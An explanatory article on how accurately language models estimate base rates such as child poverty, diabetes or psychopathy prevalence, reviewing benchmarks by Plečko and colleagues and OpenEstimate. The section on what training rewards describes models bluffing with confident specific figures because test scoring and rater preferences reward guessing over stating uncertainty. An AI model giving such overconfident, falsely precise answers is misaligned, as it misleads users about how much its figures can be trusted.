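# How reliable are language model estimates of real-world base rates in contested arguments?

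## What a base rate is and how a language model arrives at one

A base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a defined population that has a given property at a given time, such as the share of American children who lived in poverty in 2021 or the share of adults who have diabetes. Arguments about crime, health, war and public opinion rely on such figures, because anyone who calls a problem serious or trivial is usually assuming something about how common it is. Many people now get these figures from a chatbot, which runs on a large language model. The model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to give useful answers.

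Polls give only a rough idea of how many people quote AI answers in arguments. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites polling by Ipsos in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to find information. The share who then quote what they find against someone in an argument is presumably smaller.

### Two rates for the same children

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022), 15.3% of American children were poor in 2021 by the official poverty measure, and 5.2% were poor by the Supplemental Poverty Measure. Neither rate is a mistake, and both come from the same agency and household survey.

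The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) sets out how the official and supplemental measures define being poor. The official poverty line is three times the cost of a minimum food budget in the early 1960s, adjusted for inflation, and statisticians compare it with a family's cash income before tax. The supplemental line is based on recent spending on food, clothing, housing and utilities, adjusted for local housing costs. The supplemental measure also adds tax credits and benefits such as food assistance to a family's income, then subtracts taxes, work expenses and medical bills. In 2021 Congress enlarged the Child Tax Credit, and the credit as a whole lifted 2.9 million children over the supplemental line. The official rate did not reflect this because it excludes tax credits.

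Someone who says that government spending nearly halved child poverty in a year (from 9.7% to 5.2%) and someone who says that child poverty barely moved (from 16.0% to 15.3%) can both cite the Census Bureau. The child poverty rate is therefore a contested figure, meaning one whose size, definition or relevance the parties dispute. The official measure suits historical comparison because it has the longer record, going back to 1959. The supplemental measure comes closer to what a family can spend but requires more estimation. No rule of thumb converts one rate into the other. In 2025 both measures gave a rate of 13.4% for children, but for people aged 65 and over the official rate was 9.8% and the supplemental rate was 15.4%, largely because older people pay more of their own medical costs.

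Researchers test an estimate by comparing it with a measured value, usually from a survey or an official record, which they call the ground truth. This value can itself be wrong. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected coding errors in the supplemental poverty lines for 2019 to 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the corrected poverty rates for the whole population were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower for the years up to 2023. (A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so 10% and 12% differ by two points.) People also underreport their income in surveys. The Congressional Research Service notes that the supplemental measure for 2025 included about $42.1 billion in food assistance, while the program's own records show $95.8 billion. A model's estimate is therefore not clearly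 wrong if it differs from such a ground truth by a few tenths of a point.

A base rate depends as much on its reference class, the population over which it is counted, as on how the property is defined. The reference class fixes the denominator. Five large studies of long COVID, each using a different definition, had reported rates from 2.6% to 47.4% for the first months after infection. *Variability in Long COVID Definitions and Validation of Published Prevalence Rates* (Wisk, L'Hommedieu et al., 2025) applied all five definitions to the same 3,521 American adults who had tested positive, and found three-month rates between 31% and 42%. Changing the definition alone moved the rate by about eleven points, so most of the published spread must come from differences in whom each team studied, when, and how it asked.

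One person belongs to many reference classes, and each may have its own rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Hajek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), thinks part of the problem disappears once we treat every probability as conditional on something, but concedes that the practical question of which class a reasoner should use remains. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual.

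### From a base rate to a conclusion

Why would anyone fight over a few percentage points? Suppose a screening test catches 90% of the people who have some condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. The test flags somebody. The chance that this person has the condition depends on the base rate *b*:

chance = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

For 10,000 people the arithmetic runs as follows.

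| Base rate | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 32.1% |
| 41% | 3,690 of 4,100 | 590 of 5,900 | 86.2% |
| 45% | 4,050 of 4,500 | 550 of 5,500 | 88.0% |

When the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, a flag from the same test goes from being right one time in twelve to about one time in three, which might well justify a second look.

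Psychopathy has published rates close to those two. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and arrived at 4.5%. With the Hare checklist alone, an interview-based instrument that many specialists regard as the gold standard, the rate was 1.2%. If an employer screened applicants with the test above, a flagged applicant would have roughly a 30% chance of being a psychopath by the broad figure and a 10% chance by the narrow one. (In practice the test's own hit rate would also shift with the definition, which makes matters worse.)

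The lower half of the table shows that a four-point error in the base rate nearly quadruples the answer when the condition is rare but hardly changes it when the condition is common. An estimator that is within four points on average on a benchmark can therefore be useful or useless, depending on what people ask it about.

### Recall, inference and retrieval

A model can produce a figure by recalling a published one, which works best when many documents repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a version of this for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. In their setting, the rate at which a model makes up facts after its initial training is at least roughly the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur once, the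 model should make up at least about a fifth of birthdays. Models almost never get country capitals wrong, because so many documents mention them. By the same logic, a model is more likely to correctly recall the national poverty rate, which is in the news every September, than the rate for one age group in one county. Even when a model recalls a published figure accurately, it can be the figure for the wrong year, or the official poverty rate when the argument was about the supplemental one.

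A model can still infer a base rate from related material when nobody has published the figure or the model did not memorize it in training. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge, such as how a property is distributed across a population. Its example is a 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks for her baseline chance of having diabetes. No headline statistic matches her, so the model has to combine a national rate with what it has learned about age, sex and weight. It can learn such a pattern because diabetes becomes more common with age and weight, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other facts. Whether current models have learned the pattern well enough is an empirical question.

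The remaining route is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents or data before it answers, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. Shao accepts that searching can improve accuracy but stresses that errors persist, citing Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. For contested figures, a more likely problem is that reputable sources give different numbers. A search for child poverty in 2021 can turn up 15.3% on one page and 5.2% on another, along with supplemental rates that predate the 2026 correction. If the chatbot gives a link, the reader can at least check a retrieved figure, but readers have no dependable way to tell a recalled figure from an inferred one, because both appear in the same kind of sentence.

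### What people write about, and what training rewards

Recall and inference both draw on text, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this mismatch reporting bias. Writers leave out what everyone takes for granted and dwell on the unusual. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares deaths with news coverage for fifteen causes that made up 76% of American deaths in 2023. According to a summary in the newspaper Ara, *What do we die of?* (2025), heart disease accounted for 29% of deaths in the comparison and 4.1% of death-related coverage in the New York Times, while homicide accounted for under 1% of deaths and 52% of death-related coverage on Fox News. Text also contains people's mistaken beliefs about the sizes of groups.

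A program that only counted mentions would rank these dangers in almost the reverse order. The evidence on whether language models do the same is mixed. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that the surplus of unlikely events in text may help explain why models of that period had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects. Smaller models were known to exaggerate reporting bias, but very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, seemed to overcome some forms of it. Colour is an easy case, though, and newer models have long since replaced those in both papers. Training text includes mortality tables as well as crime reports, so reporting bias probably does the most damage where no widely repeated statistic exists to counter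 it and the model has to infer the rate.

The way models are tested also encourages them to guess when they have little information. Developers compare models on tests, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

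They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining scores zero, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75%. They gave equivalent instructions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since been superseded. With penalties of three and of nine points, all four scored below zero on the 4,326 questions, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every one.

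People who rate answers during training push models in the same direction. They often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the training then rewards confidence (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). For a base rate, the honest alternative to a guess is usually a range. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bluffing answer tends to be specific, such as "September 30" when the evidence supports only "sometime in autumn". Answering "14%" when the evidence supports only "somewhere between 10% and 20%" is the same kind of bluff. The model may well have the information needed to give a range. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, although an open question about a percentage is harder than either.

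### Closeness, stated doubt and stability

A model's figure can be reliable in three ways: it can be close to the true value, have the right uncertainty attached, and stay the same when someone asks the question differently. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A model can state its uncertainty about a base rate as a confidence level or as a range. Confidence levels are judged by calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model answers ten questions such as "Is this rate above or below 10%?" with 80% confidence each time, it should get about eight right if it is well calibrated. Getting only five right would indicate overconfidence. Ranges are judged by coverage, which is the share of them that contain the true value. If a model gives ten ranges and states that each is 90% likely to contain the true value, about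 nine should. If only four do, coverage is 40% and the ranges are far too narrow. A model can get high coverage by giving very wide ranges, such as 0% to 100%, so coverage means little without the width of the ranges. Ten questions are also too few for fine judgements, since a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by luck alone.

Stability has to be tested separately, because a single answer cannot reveal it. A model should give a different number when a user adds "after taxes and benefits", since that asks for a different quantity. The worry is that its estimate of the same quantity will change with the phrasing, a figure mentioned earlier or the opinion of the person asking. Suppose a model tells one user that 15% of American children were poor in 2021, and tells another that 95% were not poor. Each answer is close to a Census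 Bureau figure, but the second implies a child poverty rate of 5%, and neither user would have any reason to suspect the inconsistency.

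## A test against ten datasets on the US population

In November 2025, Plečko and colleagues released a benchmark that tests how well models can recall or infer rates for groups within the US population. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that AI now has a universal way to approximate distributions, and the researchers wanted to know whether that holds for facts about people. Statistical theory gives a reason to doubt it, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five racial groups and six age bands make 60 groups. Adding four levels of education makes 240, few of which will have a published rate for anything.

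### The tasks and the two ways of asking

The ground truth comes from ten American datasets, most of them from 2021 to 2023. Seven are surveys covering work and income, physical health, health behaviour, medical spending, drug use, household finances and political views. Three are federal statistics on who earns which degrees, who works in which occupations, and whom police arrest for which crimes. The researchers built 75 simpler tasks from these datasets, in which the rate depends on one trait, such as diabetes by state or party affiliation by age. They also built 94 harder tasks with two to five traits, which draw on four of the surveys and have yes-or-no outcomes, such as depression by age, education, sex, race and income. Even a large survey may contain few people who share five traits, so for the harder tasks the researchers fitted a statistical model to the survey and took its estimates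 as the true rates.

Elicitation is the procedure for getting an estimate from a person or a model, including the exact question. Plečko and colleagues used two kinds. In the first, they asked about a single person: "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options A for yes and B for no. With an open-weight model, which anybody can download, researchers can read the probability of each possible next piece of text. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.01 and "B" a probability of 0.03, its implied rate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Because models tend to favour an option for its position in the list, they also swapped the labels and averaged the results.

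In the second kind, the researchers asked for the probability that a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The model chose among 22 options: 0%, 100%, and twenty bands of five points each. They counted each band as its midpoint, so "20%–25%" became 22.5%.

People in an argument want a percentage, so the direct question is much closer to what they type. It still differs from a real conversation, because a chatbot can reason in writing before giving a number, while the open-weight models in the benchmark had to pick a letter immediately. The sample question, as printed, also doesn't name a country or a year, although the answer key is a 2023 American survey. A model that answered for the world, or for 2015, would lose points even though the question didn't specify the US or 2023.

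### What a score means in percentage points

For each group in a task, the researchers add up the gaps between the true share and the model's share over all possible answers. They then average these sums, weighting each group by its size. With a true rate *p* and a model's estimate *q* for a single yes-or-no question, the distance is

distance = |*p* − *q*| + |(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)| = 2|*p* − *q*|

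They compare this with the distance of an uninformed baseline. One such baseline splits its answer evenly, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. Another answers 0% if fewer than half of the whole population have the property and 100% otherwise. Whichever comes closer to the truth sets the zero point:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / baseline's distance), or 0 if that is negative

Suppose the true rate is 20% and the model's answer is 30%. The model's distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An answer of 50% would be 0.6 away and an answer of 0% would be 0.4 away, so 0.4 is the figure to beat, and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.4) = 50. (The researchers intend 100 to mean that a model's answers are indistinguishable from the survey's, given sampling error, but the printed formula leaves out that allowance.)

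The same score can correspond to very different errors. The table shows this for tasks with a single rate, using a score of 33, the best average any open-weight model achieved on the harder tasks.

| True rate | Closer uninformed guess | Its error, in points | Model's error at a score of 33, in points | Best score the answer bands allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 0% | 5 | 3.4 | 50 |
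| 20% | 0% | 20 | 13.4 | 88 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 48% | 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 75 |

Readers therefore cannot use an average score to work out how many percentage points of error to allow for. A model that is off by 13 points on a rate of 20% scores as well as one that is off by about one point on a rate of 48%.

The last column comes from the five-point bands, which make it impossible to beat the baseline on some rates. If the true rate is 1%, the answer "0%" only equals the baseline, and "0%–5%" counts as 2.5%, which is worse. The bands are also too coarse for some of the disputes that matter most. For example, the two published rates of psychopathy, 1.2% and 4.5%, fall in the same band. The scale also has no extra penalty for very bad answers, so a model that is 60 points off gets the same zero as one that just misses the baseline.

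### Why the direct question doubled the scores

These are the best average scores for open-weight models.

| Question | 75 simpler tasks | 94 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About a single person | 22 | 17 |
| For the probability | 41 | 33 |

In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2025, Plečko and colleagues report results for individual models on the harder tasks. With the direct question, Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 17 to 33, Google's Gemma 3 27B from 13 to 33, and Meta's Llama 3 70B from 7 to 27, while the small Llama 3 8B got worse. The models had not changed, so the single-person question must have failed to elicit much of the information most of them had learned.

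This is probably because a question about one person has a most likely answer. If 20% of a group has used a drug, the best guess about any one member is "no". A model that has learned to give the best guess confidently will put nearly all of its probability on "no" and score close to zero, even if it encodes the rate exactly.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) had already shown this with individual predictions in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. Their software package, folktexts, turns census records into questions. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 Americans from a 2018 survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gave and the share of people given that probability who earned that much. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the error was 0.24 (24 percentage points)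 when they read the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, and 0.05 when they asked for a number. The assistant version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, improved from 0.21 to 0.11, but Yi 34B got slightly worse.

GPT-4o mini distinguished high earners from low earners about equally well with multiple-choice and numeric questions. Given one high earner and one low earner, it ranked the high earner higher 85% of the time with multiple choice and 83% of the time with the numeric question. The question format did change how it expressed uncertainty. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant had pushed multiple-choice probabilities towards 0 or 1, whether or not the facts justified that confidence. Raw models had the opposite problem, with probabilities too close to 0.5.

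The same problem affects estimates of political opinion. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two ways of estimating what demographic groups think about political issues, again with GPT-4o mini. When the model simulated people one at a time, nearly all of them gave the most probable answer, so the group appeared to agree far more than it really did. Asking the model for the distribution of answers in the group worked better. This also limits what we can conclude from an older, more pessimistic result. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put census questions to 43 models and found that their answers were, on average, no closer to the American population's than an even split across the options. That experiment also inferred a distribution from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so it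 does not show how the same models would have done if asked for percentages.

A model that gave every person the same probability, equal to the overall share of high earners, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. Cruz and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. At least one model was well calibrated on each of their five prediction tasks, but it was not the same model every time, so a user would have needed some real data to know which one to trust.

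### The overall average beats the models

The baselines in the scoring formula represent a person who knows almost nothing. Plečko and colleagues also tested a better-informed baseline, which gives every group the true overall rate. For example, it uses the correct share of Americans with diabetes but assigns the same risk to a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old. This baseline scored 46 on the harder tasks, while the best open-weight model scored 33.

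The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 63 of the harder tasks. They used only the direct question, because with a closed model the single-person method would mean repeating every question a hundred times or more. Both models outscored the open-weight models but fell short of the overall average. The researchers note that if that average defined the zero point, every model's score would be close to zero.

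They conclude that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions", meaning the rates at which things occur in a population. That is too strong, because a model can know a lot about how groups differ and still do worse than the overall average, which is hard to beat because it comes from the same data as the answer key. Suppose the true rates in two groups of equal size are 10% and 30%, and a model answers 25% and 45%. The model has the gap between the groups exactly right, but each answer is off by 15 points, while the overall average of 20% is off by only 10 points for each group.

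Later evidence suggests that this happens often. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored models separately on accuracy and on whether their answers varied between demographic groups as survey answers do. Models were more accurate than a prediction that ignored demographics in only seven of the 164 combinations tested. But in 134 of the 164, they picked up at least some of the real variation between groups, which a prediction that ignores demographics cannot do.

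The benchmark does support the narrower conclusion that, on average, these models' figures for specific groups were less accurate than the published figure for the whole population. Someone who wanted the rate of home ownership among college-educated women aged 35 to 44 would have done better to look up the national rate and admit that it was only a rough guide. But when a property varies greatly between groups, as diabetes does with age, even a mediocre estimate for the right group may be closer than the exact national rate.

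The models scored lower on the harder tasks than on the simpler ones, but Plečko and colleagues found no clear decline as the groups narrowed from two traits to five, perhaps because they had few tasks at each level. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) did find that the error of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B grew with every trait added to the description of a group. That experiment concerned the ratings people would give rather than prevalence, so it is only suggestive here.

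### Did the models remember tables or work out rates?

Scores on the simpler tasks were highest for arrests, census data, degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact tables for all of these except the census data. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Plečko and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the tables in training. In November they reported testing Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 for memorization. If these models had memorized the questions, they should have been more accurate on the tasks where they were more certain, but the researchers found no such link.

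This check could detect a memorized quiz question, but it is much less able to detect a memorized table, since a model can learn the share of women among librarians from articles that don't use the benchmark's wording. The scoring may also play a part. Many occupations are so lopsided by sex that an even split is a terrible guess, and a model can score well by predicting roughly which way they lean.

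The researchers also tested whether a model could learn rates from stories about individuals. They drew 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and 2,500 from the telephone survey on health, then had Gemma 3 27B write a short story about each person. One was about Ethan, a 22-year-old bookshop worker who had never tried marijuana. Together, the stories reflected roughly the right rates, although none gave a percentage. The researchers then continued training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories, a step called fine-tuning.

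It helped very little. With the direct question, Llama improved on six of the ten simpler drug-use tasks and Mistral on three. On the 33 harder drug-use tasks, both models scored exactly zero before and after. The health stories raised scores on some simpler tasks and lowered them on others.

This is fair evidence that small models do not automatically turn thousands of anecdotes into a percentage. It is weaker evidence about large models, or about how chatbots get their figures in practice. A set of 2,500 people is small once divided by age, sex, race and education, and a group that makes up 1% of it has only 25 members. The researchers deliberately left out summary statistics because they counted learning those as factual knowledge. But ordinary training text is full of summary statistics, and someone who quotes a chatbot's figure in an argument has no reason to care which kind of knowledge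 produced it.

Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, which could also contribute to the low scores. Most models did slightly worse on the 118 of 169 tasks that mention race or sex, but scores were also low on the other 51.

### Eleven tasks with web search

To test whether retrieval helps, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 of the harder tasks where it had scored zero. It scored zero on all 11 again.

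This result is weaker evidence against search than it sounds. The test covered only three topics, with eight tasks on marijuana, two on health insurance and one on cigarettes. The researchers had also picked these tasks because the model failed them. Scores also stop at zero, so an estimate can improve without scoring anything if it is still worse than the baseline. If the baseline were off by ten points, an estimate that went from 20 points off to 11 would still score zero. That can easily happen with these topics, because most Americans have health insurance and "everyone" is already a decent guess.

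The tasks also required rates that a search is unlikely to find. Reports on drug use commonly give rates by age or by race, but seldom for women of a particular race with a particular level of education. A search engine will return the closest published rate, which is for the wrong reference class. The raw survey files are public, so an assistant that can download data and run code could calculate the right rate, but that would test data analysis, which the researchers did not ask GPT-4.1 to do.

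### Headline rates and newer models

Each of the 169 tasks specifies at least one trait, so none covers a headline rate such as the number of Americans with diabetes or the share of households that own their home. People cite these headline rates most often in arguments, and training text repeats them most. The benchmark's low scores therefore cannot show that a model will get them wrong.

The selection of models was also limited. Apart from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, they were open-weight models, several of them small even when the paper appeared. Stronger models have since replaced all the tested models. The project has a public leaderboard, and its code can test another open-weight model with a single command, so a retest would be easy. For now, the best evidence about newer models comes from related experiments, whose results conflict.

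The more encouraging study is *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), in which GPT and Gemini models generated artificial health-survey data for Colorado and Mississippi. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the average mismatch with the real survey ranged from 0.022 for GPT in Colorado to 0.046 for GPT in Mississippi. Exercise was almost right, at 0.009, and both models reproduced Colorado's healthier profile, though they slightly exaggerated it. Insurance had by far the largest mismatch, at 0.129, partly because both models generated too few uninsured people. Such models thus seem able to approximate overall distributions for many topics, but a contested figure such as the uninsured rate may be an exception.

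*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Four models simulated people from various demographic groups filling in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, producing 28,800 responses. Compared with a national health survey, the simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group the survey could check, and the excess was greatest for people on low incomes. A depression rate calculated from these responses would presumably be far too high. As with the single-person question, though, this does not show what the models would have answered if asked for the rate.

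### Arrest shares and offending

A model can match the benchmark's answers exactly and still mislead in an argument about crime, because the crime tasks use FBI arrest statistics. They ask for the sex or race of people arrested for various crimes. Plečko and colleagues describe the data as showing "crime rates by race and sex", but the figures count arrests, which depend on what people do, whether anyone reports it, and where police look.

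Suppose two groups of equal size each commit 1,000 drug offences in a year. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so 10% of its offences lead to an arrest, compared with 5% of the second group's. The first group then accounts for 67% of arrests (100 of 150) but only 50% of offences. A model that answered 67% would get a perfect score on the arrest task, but someone who quoted that figure as the group's share of offending would be off by 17 percentage points, a larger error than many that the benchmark penalizes.

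The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if police neglected the first group's neighbourhoods, or it could be negligible. We cannot tell which from arrest figures alone. Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered can help with offences such as robbery, where a victim may have seen the offender, but not with drug possession, because there is no victim to survey.

The denominator matters even for a claim about arrests. Suppose that police in a city with a million men and a million women arrest 1,000 people for some crime, and 800 of them are men. Men make up 80% of those arrested, but only 0.08% of the city's men were arrested. The benchmark's question is about the first figure, but someone judging how worried to be about a man they have just met needs the second, and even that helps only if arrests track offending.

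## How many real observations a model's estimate is worth

It is hard to tell from a benchmark score between 0 and 100 how far to trust a model's estimate. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical unit, the number of real cases someone would have to look at to do as well as the model. An estimate worth five cases is about as good as asking around the office, while one worth a thousand can stand in for a decent poll. According to the paper's abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the models' estimates are worth about five observations. How good or bad that is depends on the quantity being estimated and on how the researchers turned five observations into a rival estimate.

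### Statistics that nobody has published

The benchmark contains 178 statistics. Of these, 74 come from NHANES, an American government survey that includes medical examinations; 61 come from PitchBook, a database of private companies and their investors; and 43 come from job postings on Glassdoor. To make each statistic, a program picks up to three attributes at random and computes an average over the records that match. One statistic is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. Another is the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten people.

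Nineteen of the statistics are unfiltered figures, like the average weight of American adults, that someone has surely published. Hardly anyone will have published the average weight of adults who have diabetes and high cholesterol and take medication for depression. A model therefore has to infer most of the answers, although the researchers concede that some may have appeared in training text.

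The program discards a group if it has too few records or if its average is too close to the overall average. The difference must be at least 5% and larger than the standard error, the typical size of sampling error. This stops a model from doing well by always giving the overall average, but lets some noise into the answer key. A group that did not really differ from everyone else would still have an average more than one standard error from the overall average nearly a third of the time. The 5% minimum removes some of these flukes, though probably not all of them in small groups. The real observations compared with the model's estimates come from the same records as the answer key, so they share its flukes, which the model's estimates cannot do.

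### Scoring a belief instead of a number

Renda and colleagues asked each model for a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs about a quantity before new data arrive, rather than a single best guess. For an average, such as a salary, the model gave the centre and width of a bell curve. For a proportion, it gave the two parameters of a beta distribution, α and β, which work roughly like counts of imaginary people with and without the property. Beta(2, 18) and Beta(200, 1800) are both centred on 10%, but the second represents far more confidence.

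The researchers compare the model's estimates in several ways with a statistical baseline that uses five real records from the relevant group and no other information about the subject.

The error ratio is the model's average error divided by the baseline's, so a ratio below one means the model is more accurate on average. The win rate is the share of statistics on which the model's error is smaller. A model can have a high win rate and still have a larger average error than the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 10 points off on each of ten statistics, while the model is 8 points off on seven of them and 30 points off on the other three. The model's win rate is 70%, but its average error is 14.6 points, so its error ratio is 1.46.

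Both measures ignore how sure the model was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters also use, takes the whole distribution into account. If *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution and *y* is the true value, then

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

Lower scores are better. If a model gives a single number, the second term is zero and the score is just the error. For example, if the true rate is 14%, an estimate of exactly 10% scores 4. An even spread from 5% to 15% scores about 2.4 because it includes 14%. An even spread from 0% to 100% also includes 14%, but it scores about 21 because it is so wide. A model therefore does best when its estimate is exactly as precise as its knowledge allows.

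### The results for o4-mini

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They dropped the smaller Llama because it misread the units and was wrong by orders of magnitude. They used o4-mini for the detailed comparison with real data. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Data | Model beats 5 observations | Model beats 30 observations | Model plus 5 beats 5 alone | Model plus 30 beats 30 alone |
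|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 69.9% | 35.6% | 76.7% | 50.7% |
| Companies | 60.0% | 38.3% | 71.7% | 56.7% |
| Salaries | 39.1% | 8.7% | 71.7% | 45.7% |

A win rate of 50% means the model and the sample are evenly matched. On health, o4-mini won 54.8% of the time against ten observations and 45.2% against twenty, so by this measure its estimates were worth between ten and twenty observations. On companies, it was evenly matched with ten. On salaries, it won less than half the time against even five, perhaps because pay within one kind of job varies so little that a few postings give an accurate estimate.

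Another version of the paper has slightly different win rates against samples of five and thirty observations: 74.3% and 37.8% for health, 37.0% and 8.7% for salaries, and 50.8% both times for companies. With about 60 statistics on companies, a ten-point shift means that only about six results changed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. If a sample of thirty companies really is no harder to beat than a sample of five, the likely reason is that a few firms raise enormous sums, and a sample average jumps whenever it includes one.

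The models look worse when judged by average error. By the error ratio, most were no more accurate than an estimate from five observations, and some were clearly less accurate. The models were often closer than the baseline but occasionally missed by a lot, as in the example above. For someone quoting a single figure in an argument, those large misses matter more than the win rate.

The models also tended to overestimate. The researchers cut each stated distribution into four parts that the model considered equally likely, so the true value should land in the lowest part a quarter of the time. It landed there more often than that for every model. For companies, the true value also landed too often in the highest part, which means that the distributions were too narrow as well as too high. (How often a stated range contains the truth is a large subject of its own.)

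Discarding the estimates with high stated uncertainty would have worked reasonably well for health statistics, because the models' stated uncertainty tended to be higher where their errors were larger. For salaries and companies, stated uncertainty did not reliably indicate the size of the error.

Renda and colleagues varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question), the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the output, and none of these had much effect on accuracy. How they asked for the distribution did affect calibration. o4-mini did best when asked directly for the parameters, whereas GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did better when asked for percentiles. In each case, the better method produced wider distributions. The standard prompt was already elaborate, with instructions to propose at least three candidate distributions, work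 out what each implied and justify the choice, so people who type a one-line question into a chatbot may not get answers of the same quality.

### What five people can reveal about a prevalence

Being worth five observations is respectable for an average. Suppose adults weigh 80 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of five people will typically be off by about 9 kg, or 11% of the true value. For a base rate, five people are close to useless. The standard error of a sample proportion is

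standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of people. With a true rate of 10% and five people, this comes to 13 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. In 59% of such samples nobody has the property, so the estimate is 0%. The next possible estimate is 20%. A poll of 1,000 people would be off by about one point.

Rearranging the formula shows that a model with a typical error of *e* is worth a random sample of about *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² people, where *p* is the true rate. If the error is five percentage points, that sample is 100 people when the true rate is 50%, 36 when it is 10%, and only eight when it is 2%. The same model can be as useful as a small poll in an argument about which party people support, but almost useless in an argument about how common a rare disease is.

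The comparison understates the models' usefulness in one respect, because the five observations come from exactly the right reference class, and such observations can be hard to collect. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a surveyor has to contact about 500 people at random to find five members, while asking a model takes a few seconds.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the benchmark's results, because Renda and colleagues do not state how many of the 178 statistics are proportions. Their examples are mostly averages, such as salaries, total funding, weight and cholesterol. The headline figure of five observations is therefore mainly evidence about estimates of such quantities, and only indirectly about estimates of how common things are.

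### The baseline's flat prior

The baseline starts with a flat prior, which for a proportion treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Five records update that prior, and the estimate is one number taken from the resulting distribution. If *k* of the five people have the property, the distribution's mean is (*k* + 1)/7 and its mode, the most likely value, is *k*/5. Renda and colleagues describe their measure in terms of the mean, but their formula uses the mode, and for rare conditions this choice reverses the conclusion.

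| True rate | Average estimate, using the mean | Average error, using the mean | Average error, using the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 13.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 21% | 11.4 points | 11.8 points |
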